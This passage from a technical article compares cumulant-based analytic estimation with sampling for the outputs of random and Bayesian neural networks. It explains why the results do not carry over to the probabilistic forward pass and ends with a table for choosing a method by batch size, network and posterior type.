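The theorem gives no guarantee for any particular width, so Wu and colleagues also tested ReLU networks with up to 256 units per layer. They estimated the true averages from about 17 billion sampled inputs. For networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, their best algorithms needed around 1,000 times fewer operations than sampling. With four hidden layers, they needed 10 to 100 times fewer. Quasi-random sampling improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most ten.

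The advantage shrinks quickly with depth. With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order algorithm was worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like $(L/n)^K$, and their measurements roughly agree. Sampling error relative to the output's variance does not grow with depth. Under this conjecture, doubling the depth quadruples the squared error of the second-order algorithm, so its advantage over sampling falls by a factor of four. For the compact third-order version, the number of operations also grows with the square of the depth, and the advantage falls by a factor of 16. In narrow networks, adding higher orders can even make the estimate worse.

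The algorithms ran faster than sampling with two hidden layers, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that they are often slower, even when they use fewer operations. Their code spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which run in slow Python. In the ARM comparison, by contrast, the analytic method ran as compiled code and sampling used the Python library.

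The algorithms were especially good at rare events. Wu and colleagues used a third-order algorithm, with about as many operations as 5,695 samples, to estimate the probability that a unit exceeds a high threshold. For probabilities near two in a million, the algorithm's relative error was below 30%, while that many samples would almost always include no such case. A Gaussian with the sampled mean and variance did worse. It performed about as well as one with the mean and variance from second-order propagation, so most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants, which the PFP also ignores.

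### Why the result does not carry over to the PFP

The PFP has random weights and a fixed input, while the theorem has fixed weights and random inputs. With fixed weights, a weighted sum is linear in the random quantities, so a simple exact rule gives its cumulants of every order from theirs. With random weights, each term is a product of two random quantities. The rules for the mean and covariance are known, but higher-order cumulants would need new rules and a new error analysis.

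Training is the larger obstacle, because the proof relies on random weights, which make the correlations between units small and the high-order cumulants smaller still. According to ARC, specific higher-order deviations can become much more important in a trained network, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track. ARC's 2025 article gives a simple example, a network with one hidden layer and a trained output layer. For some output weights, the largest cumulants are high-order ones, so dropping them can give a poor approximation.

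The PFP also drops the covariances, which the second-order algorithm needs to reach its error rate. It should behave like a first-order method at best, and only if training has not given many units similar weights.

Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one by gradient descent on the second-order estimate of the loss, and compared this with ordinary training on sampled inputs, using a similar number of operations per step. Ordinary training was slightly more efficient, possibly because sampling errors are independent from step to step and tend to cancel, while the bias of an analytic estimate pushes in a consistent direction. The same argument applies to training a deep Bayesian network through the PFP.

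### Choosing between them

The table gives a first choice for each common case. The pass counts for ARM processors come from tuned code and would change with better PFP operators.

| Factor | Case | First choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | One input at a time, small dense network | PFP | It takes about 1.5 ordinary passes, and sampling must generate new weights |
| Batch size | Large batches, small dense network | PFP for more than about five draws | All inputs in the batch share the generated weights |
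| Network | LeNet-5 on an ARM processor | PFP for more than about 15 draws | It takes 4 to 14 ordinary passes |
| Network | ResNet-18 on an ARM processor | Sampling for up to about 20 draws | The PFP takes 12 to 22 ordinary passes and can lose accuracy |
| Network | Large image model or transformer on a GPU | CVP, if held-out data is available to fit its scales | It takes two to three sampled passes |
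| Network | Random weights in the last layer only | Sampling the logits | The logit distribution is exact, and the draws take almost no time |
| Tails | Probabilities of rare outputs | Very many samples, or CF-Prop for a single Bayesian layer | A Gaussian can be wrong by orders of magnitude |
| Posterior | Gaussian weights trained through the pass | PFP | Sampling from these weights may give worse predictions |
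| Posterior | Gaussian weights from sampled training | PFP, after comparing its accuracy with sampling | Conversion can fail on harder data |
| Posterior | Several peaks, or an ensemble of networks | Sampling, or running every member | One mean and variance per weight cannot represent it |
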